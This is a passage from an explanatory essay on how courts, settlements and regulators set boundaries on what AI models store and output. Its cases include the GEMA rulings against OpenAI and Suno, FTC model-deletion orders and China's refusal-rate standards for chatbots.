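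The change also concerned only outputs. On 27 October CODA, a Japanese trade body whose members include publishers and animation studios, asked OpenAI to stop training on its members' works without permission, arguing that Japanese law requires permission in advance. Better control over which characters appear would not have met that demand. The source for the request is *OpenAIがSora 2を権利者のオプトアウト方式で公開し日本のコンテンツ業界団体CODAから無許諾学習の停止を求められた*, from 誰が何をしたか覚えていよう, a Japanese list of incidents involving AI companies.

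The consent rule for real people had gaps as well. MacRumors' *OpenAI Discontinuing Sora AI Video App* (2026) reports that, after criticism of deepfakes of living and dead celebrities, OpenAI stopped users from generating celebrities' faces or voices without express consent. MacRumors thinks the app lost some of its appeal because of these restrictions. Downloads had fallen 45% by January, though novelty apps often fade without such restrictions. Either way, famous faces and characters helped draw people to Sora, so OpenAI had a commercial reason to interpret removal requests narrowly.

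Disney then agreed to license more than 200 of its characters for use in Sora and to invest $1 billion in OpenAI. A list in a contract is a much clearer boundary than a request to keep "our characters" out, but this one was little used. Axios' *OpenAI to discontinue Sora video app* (2026) reports that the deal ended in March 2026, when OpenAI decided to close Sora, and that no money had changed hands. OpenAI shut the app on 26 April and scheduled outside developers' access to end on 24 September, according to its *What to know about the Sora discontinuation*.

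Sora may return under another owner. IT之家's *消息称OpenAI计划“复活”Sora* (2026), a Chinese summary of a report in The Information, says that in October OpenAI was in talks to hand the model to a startup that would offer it as a professional film-making tool. A studio that had listed its characters with OpenAI would then need to know whether the new owner would keep blocking them, since a transfer of the model's weights would not automatically include a list that OpenAI kept separately.

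### Notices about a person's likeness

Copyright is little use to most people who want a picture of themselves removed. The U.S. Copyright Office advises that the person in a picture generally can't send a section 512 notice unless they took the photo themselves, because the photographer usually owns the copyright, and a deepfake may not have a photographer.

The Take It Down Act, which became law in May 2025, fills part of this gap. The Act makes it a crime to publish intimate images of someone without their consent, including realistic fakes made with AI. Since 19 May 2026 it has also required platforms built around users' posts to accept removal notices. The person depicted, or someone acting for them, has to identify the image, give enough information to find it and state in good faith that it was published without the depicted person's consent. The platform then has 48 hours to remove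 the image and must make reasonable efforts to find and remove known identical copies. The Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, enforces these duties.

This procedure is faster than section 512 and has fewer safeguards against misuse. It includes no counter-notice and no specific penalty for a false notice, and it protects platforms that remove lawful material in good faith. The short deadline is easy to defend for intimate images, which can spread widely in a day. But a platform with 48 hours to decide has a strong incentive to remove a picture before checking whether it is lawful, and the Act gives a journalist or an adult performer no right to have a lawful picture restored.

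Like section 512, the Act also ties removal to particular copies. If someone generates a new fake of the same woman, she has to send another notice because it isn't identical to the old one. She can't use the procedure to make a separate image generator stop producing such pictures, because the Act's notice rules apply to platforms that publish users' posts.

The NO FAKES Act would go further, but it is still a bill. Its sponsors reintroduced it in April 2025, and it will lapse unless Congress passes it before the current term ends in early January 2027. It would give everyone a federal right over realistic digital replicas of their voice and appearance, with exceptions for uses such as news, commentary and parody. Platforms would have to remove a replica after a notice and use digital fingerprints to catch further copies. The bill would also make companies liable for tools designed mainly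 to produce unauthorised replicas of particular people. A general image generator has many other uses and would probably fall outside that rule, even if it could draw the woman's face on request.

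## What a court order covers

If letters and notices fail, a studio can sue for an injunction, a court order to do or stop doing something, with a penalty for breach. The judge then has to state the boundary specifically enough that the company knows what to do, and broadly enough that a small change doesn't get around it. An order "not to infringe the studio's copyright" would be too vague, since it would only tell the company to obey the law, while an order not to produce one particular picture would still let it draw the same hero facing the other way.

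### Exact wording and the core of a breach

Under Rule 65(d) of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, an injunction from a US federal court must state its terms specifically and describe in reasonable detail what it forbids or requires. The judge can't do this by referring to the complaint or another document. A judge can fine or jail someone who disobeys, so the defendant shouldn't have to guess what the order means.

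An order can describe the banned act in detail and still cover many works. In Walt Disney v. Powell (1990), a souvenir seller sold shirts with mice that looked like Mickey and Minnie. The federal appeals court in Washington let the injunction protect Disney's other characters too, because the seller had infringed repeatedly and seemed likely to do so again.

German courts also require a clear order, but they don't read it literally. Under the core theory (*Kerntheorie*), an order against one act also covers acts that differ in detail but share the characteristic features of the original breach. If a court forbids a shop to advertise a television with an invented discount of 30%, the shop can't switch to an invented discount of 35%. Without this rule, the plaintiff would have to sue again over every variation. But a defendant may not find out that the order covers a variation until the court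 imposes a fine.

In 2014, Germany's Federal Court of Justice limited the core rule by holding that an order about certain photographs did not cover photographs that were not part of the case. The rule therefore extends an order to new ways of using a work but not to new works, which the order against Powell did cover.

### Renamed songs and reworded insults

Napster let users copy music files from one another's computers and kept a searchable index of the file names. In July 2000 Marilyn Hall Patel, a federal judge in San Francisco, ordered it to stop helping users copy the record companies' music. The Ninth Circuit found the order too broad in February 2001 because it made Napster alone responsible for finding every infringing file.

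Patel's new order, in March 2001, divided the work between the record companies and Napster. For each recording, the companies had to supply the title, the artist, a statement that they owned the rights, and the name of at least one file on Napster that contained it. Napster then had three business days to block it. Because users could name files anything, both sides also had to look for variant file names and misspellings. Users kept inventing new ones, some in pig Latin.

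Napster replaced its text filter with one that recognised the recording itself, and took the service offline in July 2001 while it worked on the change. It said the new filter blocked 99.4% of the material identified to it. Judge Patel wanted all of it blocked and kept the service shut. In March 2002 the Ninth Circuit upheld her order. It held that she could demand a filter that didn't depend on file names, because users had got around the text filter by renaming files. The court also rejected Napster's complaint that the order was vague, because searching an index for listed works is a clear instruction.

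The law professor Lawrence Lessig objected in *Free Culture* (2004) that if blocking 99.4% of infringing copies isn't good enough, the target is the technology and not the infringement. He has a point, because no filter is perfect. If users attempted a million forbidden copies a day, such a filter would still let 6,000 through. But the percentage had a clear meaning, because a file either contained a listed recording or did not. For a filter meant to catch a film character, the percentage depends on which outputs count as the character.

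A Facebook user shared an article about Eva Glawischnig-Piesczek, a leading Austrian Green politician, and called her, among other things, a corrupt oaf. The Austrian courts considered the comment unlawful and asked the EU's Court of Justice which other posts they could order Facebook to remove, and whether those could include reworded versions of the comment. EU law does not allow a court to make a host monitor everything its users store.

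In Glawischnig-Piesczek v Facebook Ireland (2019), the Court of Justice allowed an order to cover identical posts, whoever wrote them, and equivalent ones. An equivalent post has essentially the same message and contains elements listed in the order, such as the person's name. Its wording must be close enough that the host can rely on automated search tools and does not have to make its own assessment.

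Suppose the order listed the politician's name and the word "corrupt". A post that called her a corrupt clod would be easy to find and carry the same message. A post claiming she had sold her vote for a holiday might be just as defamatory, but someone would have to judge it separately, so it would probably fall outside the order.

This limit protects hosts, which store what other people write. A chatbot's maker has a weaker claim to it because its own system writes the text. In the first of two Munich cases about AI and music, the court expected the company to make some of the assessments that Facebook did not have to make.

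### Nine song lyrics

GEMA, the German society that licenses music for composers, lyricists and publishers, sued two OpenAI companies over the lyrics of nine songs. The songs were Kristina Bach's "Atemlos"; "36 Grad" by Thomas Eckart, Inga Humpe, Peter Plate and Ulf Leo Sommer; Herbert Grönemeyer's "Bochum" and "Männer"; Reinhard Mey's "Über den Wolken"; Jan Vetter's "Junge"; and Rolf Zuckowski's children's songs "Es schneit", "In der Weihnachtsbäckerei" and "Wie schön, dass du geboren bist". The Munich Regional Court I (LG München I) largely found for GEMA on 11 November 2025 in *Unzulässige Vervielfältigung durch Memorisierung von Werken im und durch KI-Sprachmodell*.

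GEMA's lawyers had asked ChatGPT simple questions in German, such as what a song's lyrics were, how the chorus went, and what the first verse was. They used GPT-4 and custom assistants built on GPT-4o. ChatGPT did not search the web, so it could not have looked up the words on a lyrics site while answering.

The court inferred from the answers that the models had memorised the lyrics. OpenAI did not dispute that the lyrics had been in the training data. The questions contained little more than a song title, yet the answers contained recognisable lyrics, which the court considered too long and complex to have appeared by chance.

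OpenAI argued that the lawyers had provoked the answers by testing their prompts several times and by instructing the custom assistants that they were experts who knew all song lyrics. To show how a user can steer a model, it presented a riddle of 13 questions whose answers together formed lines from "Atemlos" and "36 Grad". The questions included another word for "without breath", six times six, and the surname of the goalkeeper Manuel in Germany's 2014 World Cup team. The court thought the riddle supported GEMA, because GEMA's own questions were nothing like it.

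The inference seems sound for most of the songs. A model is very unlikely to produce the first verse and chorus of "Über den Wolken" word for word from the title unless it has learned them. The evidence is weaker for "Männer", where the matching passage was 15 words of short, parallel sentences. The court did not ask for Cooper and colleagues' comparison with texts the model has never seen, which would have been a stricter test.

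OpenAI's main legal argument was that the model stores no particular text, only what it has learned from the training data as a whole, and that nobody can point to a set of parameters that represents a song. Hamburg's data protection authority had made a similar argument about names. LG München I replied that copyright covers copies in any form. It gave the examples of MP3 files, which leave out part of the original sound but still count as copies, and some image files, which scatter the information about a picture throughout the file. The court considered it enough that the model could generate text in which the lyrics were recognisable, whatever the mechanism.

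OpenAI also relied on the exception for text and data mining, which allows copying needed to analyze works automatically. The court accepted that the exception applies to AI training and can cover copies made while preparing the training data. It does not cover lyrics that stay in the finished model, because those copies serve no further analysis.

### One order for the model and one for its outputs

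The court issued two prohibitions. Without GEMA's consent, OpenAI may not:

1. copy the nine lyrics "in whole or in part" in language models, "as happened in models 4 and 4o";
2. copy them or make them available to the public in a chatbot's outputs, in whole, in part or in adapted form, as happened in the answers that GEMA's lawyers had recorded.

For each breach the court can impose a fine of up to €250,000, or detention of up to six months.

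An output filter might be enough to comply with the second prohibition, but it would do nothing about the first, which concerns the weights. OpenAI told the court that current research offers no way to make a model unlearn particular content. In its discussion of the mining exception, the court put the risk of such technical limits on the developer. It said that if memorisation can't be prevented, the exception doesn't cover training on copyrighted works at all. OpenAI can therefore buy a licence or use a model that does not contain the lyrics.

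The list of nine texts is exact, but before training a new model OpenAI would still have to find the forum posts and birthday greetings that quote them.

The second prohibition leaves unclear when a user, rather than OpenAI, is responsible for an output. The court held OpenAI responsible because simple questions had produced the outputs, and said that responsibility may pass to a user who provokes an infringing answer. OpenAI's riddle would presumably count as provocation. But the order doesn't mention prompts, so the parties could still disagree about a user who supplies the first two lines and asks for the third.

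GEMA also asked for a third prohibition, against presenting altered lyrics as the work of the original writers. The court refused because it found no serious effect on the writers' personal rights and the altered lyrics were already banned as outputs. ChatGPT may still name who wrote a song and describe what it is about.

### How short a part counts

The court's findings on individual songs clarify what "in part" means. ChatGPT reproduced the chorus of "36 Grad" exactly and followed it with a made-up first verse. The court found the 25-word chorus original enough to be protected on its own, citing its rhymes, rhythm and the way it turns a complaint about life being hard into its opposite. It reached the same conclusion about the 15 words from "Männer".

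The invented verses around these passages made no difference, because LG München I asked whether the original's creative elements were still recognisable in the output rather than comparing the overall impression of the two texts. This is stricter on the company than the Ninth Circuit's test of overall concept and feel.

A filter that compares whole answers with whole lyrics would therefore miss some of what the order forbids, while one that blocks any shared phrase would block far too much. "Es schneit" opens with "Es schneit! Es schneit!" ("It's snowing! It's snowing!"), and the court protected the eight-line chorus, not that everyday phrase. An engineer has to choose a length in between, and the judgment doesn't specify one because protection depends on originality, not word count.

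OpenAI objected that "in part" and "adaptation" were too vague for an order. The court answered that the claim was as definite as it could be, because nobody could list every possible excerpt and alteration, and GEMA shouldn't have to sue again over each one. The court thought it reasonable to expect OpenAI to use the recorded outputs as examples when judging whether other outputs were also forbidden.

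The Court of Justice had ruled that Facebook could not be required to make this kind of independent judgement. The difference is defensible because LG München I treated OpenAI as the direct infringer, responsible for its training data and model design, and not as an intermediary for other people's posts. The instruction is still demanding, because OpenAI has to predict how a judge would rate the originality of any fragment of nine songs, while Facebook has to look for posts that resemble one sentence about one person.

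An American judge would also find the order odd, because it identifies the lyrics and the forbidden outputs by referring to exhibits in the case file, while Rule 65(d) requires the description to be in the order itself. Copying the texts into the order would easily fix that. The word "adaptation" would be harder to fix, because a more detailed definition might allow the altered verses that GEMA wanted to stop.

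### Later models

Before the judgment, OpenAI withdrew GPT-4 from ChatGPT in Germany on 30 April 2025 and introduced GPT-5 on 7 August. If the words "as happened in models 4 and 4o" limited the order to those two models, half of the first prohibition was already obsolete when the court issued it.

The better reading is that the two models are examples of the forbidden act. The prohibition refers to language models in general, and the court said the reference to the two models served to identify the infringements GEMA was complaining about. Under the core rule, storing the same lyrics in a later model would be the same kind of act. The court also held that only a binding promise backed by a penalty removes the risk that an infringer will repeat its conduct. OpenAI had made no such promise, so withdrawing an old model did not remove that risk.

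The order's first prohibition applies to a later model only if that model has memorised the nine lyrics. The court distinguished memorisation from extracting general information about language, so a model could be trained on the lyrics without breaching this prohibition. The judgment does not establish whether GPT-5 has memorised them. GEMA would have to raise that in enforcement proceedings, with new evidence of a breach.

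The list of songs stays fixed even as the models change. The European Audiovisual Observatory, which reports on media law, notes that the decision concerns only the lyrics of these nine songs. Based on the Federal Court of Justice's ruling on photographs, GEMA would probably need a new order if it found the lyrics of a tenth song in ChatGPT's answers, although the first judgment would make the second case much easier to argue.

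### What compliance may cost

OpenAI told the court that an open-ended order might force it to withdraw ChatGPT from Germany, and argued that this would be wholly disproportionate in a case about nine song lyrics. It cited ChatGPT's value for education, research and the economy, and asked for at least six months to comply if it lost.

LG München I did not decide whether a court can ever refuse a copyright injunction as disproportionate. It said OpenAI had not met the strict conditions for refusal in any case, since it had shown no special hardship beyond what every injunction causes. The court considered the public's interests only indirectly, and said people could turn to other providers whose models are licensed or don't infringe. It added that OpenAI could also take out a licence.

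The court also refused the six months. GEMA had sent OpenAI a formal warning on 6 November 2024, a year before the judgment. OpenAI had said that training a new model takes six months, so the court thought it could have trained one in that time. This further supports the broader reading of the order, since the court evidently expected a new model to be free of the lyrics.

German law lets an infringer who is not at fault pay compensation instead of obeying an injunction that would cause disproportionate damage. OpenAI could not use this option because the court found that it had been at least negligent. In 2021, researchers including an OpenAI employee had published evidence of memorisation in one of the company's models, with the company's cooperation.

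The reasoning about time is persuasive as far as the warning goes, but less convincing about scale. If every rights holder with nine works can demand a model without them, a company that retrains once for GEMA will face the next demand before it has finished. The court would presumably answer that the company should have bought licences before training, and a judge who regards the copying as unlawful from the start has little reason to reduce the company's costs afterwards. But a company can only buy a licence if somebody can grant one. GEMA can do so for the many thousands of songwriters it represents, but no comparable body represents everyone who has posted a poem online.

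The order is not final. According to *GEMA v. OpenAI*, an undated case summary, the dispute has moved to the Munich Higher Regional Court. *KI-Urteil* (2026), a news report from the German music site laut.de, described the appeal as still under way on 31 July 2026. GEMA could enforce the order before the appeal was decided if it put up security of €200,000 for each prohibition.

### Six pieces of music

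On the same day in July, the Munich court decided GEMA's case against Suno, an American company whose system generates songs from a text prompt. The judgment, LG München I (2026), concerns the music, and expressly not the lyrics, of "Atemlos durch die Nacht", "Daddy Cool", "Rasputin", "Big in Japan", "Forever Young" and the chorus of "Mambo No. 5".

GEMA's staff and lawyers entered the original lyrics, the title and a style such as "Latino Pop", but nothing about melody, harmony or rhythm. They used the same prompt over and over:

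| Work | Identical prompts |
|---|---|
| "Atemlos durch die Nacht" | 176 |
| "Big in Japan" | 124 |
| "Daddy Cool" | 14 |
| "Forever Young" | 12 |
| "Rasputin" | 8 |
| "Mambo No. 5" (chorus) | 4 |

Suno produces two recordings for each prompt, so the 176 attempts at "Atemlos" would have given GEMA about 352 to choose from. GEMA said it had submitted the recording that showed the infringement most clearly, and that others infringed too. The chance of getting a match rises with every attempt, so a recording selected this way is poor evidence of what an ordinary user hears. It is better evidence of what the model can reproduce, if the match is too close to be a coincidence.

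Suno argued that the lyrics made the resemblance unavoidable, because the number of syllables and the stresses largely determine rhythm and melodic contour. This argument has some merit for rhythm but is harder to believe for melody, because many tunes can fit the same verse. Suno also said that its parameters could not hold even 1% of the training data. That makes it implausible that the model stored everything, but six famous songs would need very little of the space.

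The resulting order goes further than the one against OpenAI. It prohibits storing the six works in a model's parameters in Germany, "as happened" in Suno's versions 3.5 and 4, and reproducing altered versions of them in outputs. It also prohibits communicating the works to the public by offering such a model or a music generator that uses one. The court rejected GEMA's claim under the separate right of making works available to the public. The order also prohibits copying the works in the United States to train a music model.

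A German ban on training in America is unusual. The court based its jurisdiction on a German statute that lets a collecting society bring all its claims against one infringer in the same place, even if the infringements happened in different places. It acknowledged that a state can enforce judgments only on its own territory, or elsewhere with the other state's consent. If Suno breached the order by training in Massachusetts, for example, a German bailiff therefore couldn't stop it there, but Suno would risk fines that GEMA could try to collect in Germany.

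Suno made a good argument against the ban on storage. If its model contains a copy, the company made that copy once, during training. An injunction applies only to future acts, so there would be nothing left to prohibit. LG München I issued the ban anyway. One practical answer to Suno's argument is that companies keep copying models after training. According to the judgment, Suno's model is stored on servers in Germany so that it can respond quickly to users there. Every new server needs another copy of the weights, which is also another copy of "Rasputin" if the court is right about memorisation.

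Suno said it had since added a procedure for complaints about outputs and a filter that stops users from entering protected lyrics. GEMA replied that these measures came after the lawsuit and addressed only what users hear, not what the model contains. The ruling against Suno could still be appealed when laut.de reported it.

### Whether a model is a copy at all

The first prohibition in each Munich case depends on the finding that a model can contain a copy of a work. One week before the OpenAI judgment, an English judge rejected a related claim in Getty Images v Stability AI (November 2025), a suit by the picture agency Getty against the maker of the image generator Stable Diffusion. Getty dropped its claim about training during the trial, for lack of evidence that the training took place in the United Kingdom. It also dropped its claim about outputs after Stability blocked the prompts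 that produced them.

Getty's remaining claim was that the model itself was an "infringing copy" that Stability had imported. Mrs Justice Joanna Smith accepted that something intangible, such as a set of weights, could in principle be an infringing copy, but she held that a model that has never stored the works is not a copy of them. Getty won only on a narrow trade mark point, because early versions of the model had sometimes generated pictures with its watermarks. The judge later gave Getty permission to appeal her ruling on whether the model was an infringing copy.

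The two courts disagree less than the results suggest. Getty argued that a model is an infringing copy if making it in the United Kingdom would have infringed copyright, whether or not any picture remained inside. It did not try to prove that Stable Diffusion had memorised particular photographs. GEMA showed the Munich court nine specific texts that the models had produced. An English claimant with similar evidence would raise a question that Smith did not have to answer.

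If her approach prevails, an English order against a model would cover only its outputs unless the claimant could prove that the model stores the work. Stability blocked certain prompts and Getty's output claim went no further, so no judge had to decide whether a reworded prompt or a slightly different picture should be blocked too.

The EU's Court of Justice can settle the matter for all national courts. In Like Company v Google, a Hungarian publisher complained that Google's chatbot had reproduced parts of its online news. In April 2025, the Hungarian court asked the Court of Justice whether such an answer communicates the article to the public, whether training a model counts as copying, whether the mining exception applies, and whether the provider is responsible for what the chatbot shows users. The Munich judges knew of that case but referred no questions of their own because they considered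 the law clear. If the Court of Justice disagrees with them, the Munich appeal court would have to follow its ruling, which could remove the basis for the first prohibition.

### Boundaries drawn around files

Parties can avoid most of these difficulties by agreeing on files instead of works or models. Anthropic's settlement with book authors in Bartz v. Anthropic is the largest example. The company had downloaded millions of books from two pirate libraries. In June 2025 Judge William Alsup held that training on books was fair use but that keeping a permanent library of pirated copies was not. Anthropic then agreed to pay $1.5 billion, about $3,000 for each of roughly 480,000 books, and Alsup preliminarily approved the settlement in September.

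The boundary was very precise. A book was covered if it was in one of the two downloaded collections, had an ISBN or the equivalent Amazon number, and had been registered with the U.S. Copyright Office by certain dates. Authors could look up their titles in a list. Anthropic had to destroy the pirated files, except any it was legally required to keep as evidence.

The settlement did not require Anthropic to delete, retrain or alter any model, so an author could not use it to have her novel removed from a model's weights. It released the company from claims over its past conduct with the listed books, but not from claims about model outputs, so an author who received the money could still sue if a model reproduced her novel. It also gave no licence for future training.

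A boundary drawn around files can also miss most of the copies. The Indian news agency ANI sued OpenAI in the Delhi High Court in November 2024, and OpenAI told the court that it had put ANI's website on a block list the month before to keep it out of future training. Such a block is easy to check and obey. But newspapers and broadcasters subscribe to ANI to republish its reports, so the same stories also appear on their websites. An order limited to ANI's domain would leave those copies available, while one covering every ANI report, wherever it appears, would require OpenAI to recognise the agency's work even after an editor had cut it, given it a new headline and mixed it with a reporter's own.

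## When a regulator draws the boundary

A regulator can decide what must be removed without waiting for someone to list their songs or photographs. Regulators have done this in very different ways. American and Korean authorities have ordered companies to destroy models because of the data used to build them. China's standards list unwanted subjects and set pass marks for a model's answers. For dangerous biology, companies rely largely on specialists to say which knowledge is too hazardous.

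These boundaries differ in how easily a company can tell what falls inside them, whether an outsider can check that, and who is worse off if a boundary is too wide.

### Models built from unlawful data

The best-known case is one the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) brought against Everalbum, the Californian maker of a photo storage app called Ever. The FTC alleged that the company had switched on face recognition for most users without asking, and that it had promised to delete the photos of people who closed their accounts but kept them. Everalbum, which also traded as Paravision, sold face recognition technology to businesses.

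The FTC's settlement with Everalbum became final in 2021. The *Agreement Containing Consent Order* required the company to destroy "any models or algorithms developed in whole or in part using Biometric Information" from Ever's users. That information included photos of their faces. The definition sets no minimum share of the data used, so read literally, it could require Everalbum to destroy a model even if only one user's photos were among the data.

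Under this definition, the order depends only on what went into the model. It doesn't matter what the model can do or whether its weights contain personal data, which is disputed.

Everalbum had to work out for itself which models were affected. It had 90 days to delete them and confirm the deletion to the FTC in a written statement sworn under penalty of perjury. The same deadline applied to face embeddings, but the company could keep those of users who gave express consent in time. The order made no such exception for models.

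Two later orders used similar wording. In 2022 WW International, formerly Weight Watchers, and its subsidiary Kurbo settled a case about a weight management app for children. In the Justice Department's *Weight Management Companies Kurbo Inc. and WW International Inc*, FTC chair Lina Khan said the companies had illegally collected health information from users as young as eight. They paid $1.5 million. According to *FTC Takes Action Against Company for Collecting Children's Personal Information* (2022), they also had 90 days to destroy any models developed "in whole or in part" from the children's data, and had to swear they had done so.

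The pharmacy chain Rite Aid had used face recognition in its shops. The FTC's 2023 *Decision and Order* in the case covers photos and videos of customers and any data, models or algorithms "derived in whole or in part therefrom". Rite Aid had 45 days to delete them and provide a sworn statement. It also had 60 days to identify every outside recipient except government bodies, tell each one to delete the material, and demand written confirmation. Including recipients is sensible because a pharmacy may well buy its face recognition from another firm. But the order requires a sworn statement only from Rite Aid, and a recipient could ignore the company's demand.

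A company needs good records to identify the affected models. Suppose an engineer trains model A on Ever photos and then starts model B from A's weights. She also uses A to label a separate, lawful set of photos and trains model C on them. The Everalbum order plainly covers B. The company could argue either way about C, which learned from A's labels but never processed an Ever photo. The wording of the Rite Aid order probably covers C, because the labels are data derived partly from the photos. If nobody recorded where the labels came from, the company may swear in good faith that it has deleted everything while C is still in use.

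The Everalbum order lets the FTC check the sworn statement by demanding further reports and records, interviewing staff who agree, and posing as a customer. The public learns much less. In its 2022 compliance report, Paravision (Everalbum's new name) covered all the deletions in one sentence, confirming that it had sent the required statements on time. It added that it had not trained the technology it now sold on data from the Ever app, but former users of the app have no way to test either claim.

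Outsiders could object before the order became final, because the FTC publishes a proposed settlement for 30 days of comment. The FTC received two comments, according to Biometric Update's *FTC to publish compliance report on biometric privacy settlement with Paravision*.

### One named model in Korea

South Korea's data protection authority (PIPC, 2025) avoided the problem of tracing models by naming the one it wanted destroyed. Alipay had built the model to score how likely customers were to lack the money for purchases in Apple's App Store. The PIPC found that the payment service Kakao Pay had sent Alipay data on about 16 million users three times in 2018 to help build it. Kakao Pay also sent data every day from June 2019 to May 2024, covering about 40 million people in all. Kakao Pay had no valid consent, and many of those people used Android phones and had no need for an App Store score.

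In January 2025 the PIPC fined Kakao Pay about 6 billion won ($4.2 million) and Apple about 2.4 billion won, and ordered Alipay to destroy the model. Alipay had little reason to doubt which model the order meant, but the PIPC's announcement does not explain how the authority would confirm that the model had been destroyed.

Kakao Pay challenged its own sanctions in court and lost in June 2026. The Seoul Administrative Court held that users who had agreed to identity checks and billing had not agreed to the scoring (Sung, 2026, *Customer Data Leaked from Alipay*). Kakao Pay was then considering an appeal (The Asia Business Daily, *Fintech Industry on Alert After Kakao Pay's Defeat*). The lawsuit concerned Kakao Pay's fine and the orders addressed to it, so it did not test whether Alipay should have had to destroy the model.

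### A deletion without an order

The FTC has become more reluctant to order deletion. In March 2026 it settled with the dating site OkCupid, which had given users' photos to the AI company Clarifai in 2014 to train face recognition models. The settlement doesn't require anyone to delete anything. On the day the FTC released it, Commissioner Mark Meador called deleting data and algorithms "the more extreme measures", although he said all options were still available. Hughes and Whitford (2026), in *US FTC could be headed away from data-deletion remedies*, contrast this with Khan's time as chair, when such remedies were common.

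The FTC also set aside a 2024 order against the generative AI company Rytr as a burden on innovation, according to Hogan Lovells' *In rare move, FTC sets aside Rytr Order for burdening AI innovation*. It still orders companies to delete data. In June 2026, it required an education technology company to delete records the company no longer needed, after a breach exposed the information of more than 10 million students, according to Mealey's *FTC Orders Education Tech Company To Strengthen Security After Student Data Breach* (2026). But deleting surplus records costs a company much less than deleting a model.

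Clarifai says it deleted its models anyway. Reuters' *AI company deleted OKCupid user photos, data after FTC scrutiny* (2026) reports that the company certified to the FTC on 7 April that it had deleted the data, about 3 million photos. On 16 April it told the office of Lori Trahan, a Democratic member of Congress who had criticised the settlement, that it had also deleted any models trained on the photos. It did not answer Reuters' questions about how many models there were or how long they had been used. Nobody had accused Clarifai of wrongdoing, so the public has only the company's word for which models it counted as trained on the photos.

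### Deleting a whole model over a little bad data

Suppose a company trains a general model on ten trillion tokens, one million of which it took unlawfully from a patients' forum. That is one ten-millionth of the training data, yet an order worded like the one against Everalbum would require the company to delete the model. All its users would lose access because of text that probably made no noticeable difference to the model. The patients would gain little if the model had not memorised their posts.

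In *The Deletion Remedy*, Wilf-Townsend (2025) argues that model deletion can be a grossly disproportionate penalty because it applies regardless of how much the unlawful data contributed to the model. He wants courts and agencies to consider how culpable the company was, how much hardship deletion would cause, and whether a narrower remedy would be enough.

The main reply is that milder remedies let a company keep what it broke the law to get. By the time a regulator finds out, the photos have usually served their purpose, so the company loses nothing by deleting them. Rebecca Slaughter, then acting chair of the FTC, compared the remedy to making a dishonest seller give back the money. Weil's *FTC Orders Destruction of Algorithms Created From Unlawfully Acquired Data* (2021) quotes her as wanting violators to give up "not only the ill-gotten data, but also the benefits".

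The FTC also has few alternatives. Reuters notes that the agency has no authority to impose penalties for the kind of violation alleged against OkCupid, and the Everalbum order contains no fine. Without deletion, a company may have to do little more than promise to comply in future after a first offence of this kind.

A rule that applied only to models with more than a certain share of unlawful data would be easy to get around. If the limit were 5%, a company could add lawful photos until the share fell below it.

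These are good arguments for a rule that can apply to a small share, but the threat of deletion deters companies only if they believe it. The models in these cases did narrow jobs for their owners or for business customers. A regulator would find it much harder to destroy a chatbot that millions of people depend on, and the chatbot's maker knows that. Deletion also may not remove the whole benefit. Paravision described its technology as among the highest ranked in the United States in the same report that confirmed its deletions. This could mean that a firm can recover from deletion by training on better data, or that its engineers kept much of what they had learned from the old models.

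According to the law firm Perkins Coie, the FTC suggested in its complaint that Everalbum had developed its technology with improperly obtained photos, but made no legal claim on that basis. Everalbum therefore had to delete its models over something the FTC had not charged. The company settled and gave up its right to judicial review, so no court considered whether the remedy fitted the offence. Perkins Coie also believed that no earlier FTC settlement had required a company to delete algorithms, although *FTC Sanctions WW International for exploiting children's personal data* mentions such an order in the Cambridge Analytica case.

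Deletion is easiest to defend for a model like Alipay's scoring model, which had one purpose and was built on the unlawful transfers. If only a small share of a general model's training data was unlawful, a regulator could order the company to retrain without that data by a fixed date and pay for every month until then. The company would still lose most of the benefit of using the data, and users could keep using the model in the meantime.

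### Listed subjects and a pass mark

China's requirements for public chatbots mainly cover their answers. In February 2024, TC260, a national standards committee, published *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services*. In April 2025, the State Administration for Market Regulation and the Standardization Administration of China published a national standard, *Cybersecurity Technology*, which took effect that November.

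Each names 31 risks in five groups. One group covers content that violates "socialist core values", such as incitement to subvert the state, promotion of terrorism, obscenity, and anything that harms the national image. Another covers discrimination. The other three include infringement of copyright, privacy and reputation, as well as serious errors in sensitive services such as medical advice. A song lyric could therefore count as a copyright risk, and Fernando's phone number as a privacy risk.

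The company has to build three banks of questions from this list: one to test whether answers contain any of the 31 risks, one of questions the model should refuse, and one of questions it should not refuse. Testers then draw a random sample from each.

| Bank | Minimum size | Minimum sample | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| General test questions | 2,000 | 1,000 | at least 90% of answers free of all 31 risks |
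| Questions to refuse | 500 | 300 | at least 95% refused |
| Questions not to refuse | 500 | 300 | at most 5% refused |

In samples of 300, a model must refuse at least 285 of the questions from the second bank and may refuse at most 15 of those from the third. Because the result depends partly on chance, a model that would refuse 93% of all questions in the second bank still has roughly a one in ten chance of refusing the required 95% of the sample.

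The limit on wrongful refusals is the best feature of this system. A chatbot that refused everything would pass the 95% test but exceed this limit. Neither the FTC's orders nor the Munich injunctions set such a limit.

A company also can't use an output filter to fix bad answers in the 90% test, because both documents define model-generated content as the model's direct output, before any other processing. The company has to change the model itself, though further training may be enough and nothing requires it to remove the underlying knowledge.

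Letting the company write the questions weakens the 5% limit on refusals. The bank of questions the model should not refuse must cover China's political system, culture, history and heroic martyrs, among other subjects, with at least 20 questions on each. A question about how many people died in the famine of 1959 to 1961 is about history, but a nervous company might worry that a truthful answer would harm the national image. It could leave the question out of both refusal banks and train its model to refuse it. The 5% limit would then apply only to questions the company considered safe.

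Under TC260's 2024 document, the company may run the assessment itself or hire an outside agency. If it does the work itself, its legal representative and the people responsible for the safety and legal assessments must sign the report. The company submits the report when it registers its service with the authorities. A regulator can therefore see the evidence, but the document doesn't require the company to show its questions to users or researchers.

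The 2025 standard moved the question banks and the two refusal thresholds into an appendix marked "for Reference". The main text keeps the 90% pass mark and replaces the other figures with an instruction to refuse obviously extreme questions and answer all others. The standard is a recommended one, although it supports the registration process. In a note to their English version, translators at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology doubt that the standard's stricter measures are enforceable, given how fast Chinese companies compete and update their models.

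A boundary that is too wide leaves users without an answer, and it can harm publishers too. A company must not collect data from a source if more than 5% of a sample is illegal or "unhealthy", and a source can be an entire web domain. If 6% of a news site's articles fell into those categories, the company couldn't collect the other 94% either. Similarly, an FTC order can cover a whole model because of a small part of its data.

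Baidu, Alibaba Cloud, Huawei Cloud and DeepSeek helped draft the 2025 standard, alongside universities and state institutes. The list of drafters includes no consumer or press organisation.

### Knowledge that experts consider too dangerous

Tracing unlawful data would do little to remove hazardous biology knowledge from a model, since most of it comes from lawful textbooks and papers. Banning the whole subject would also keep that knowledge from doctors and vaccine researchers.

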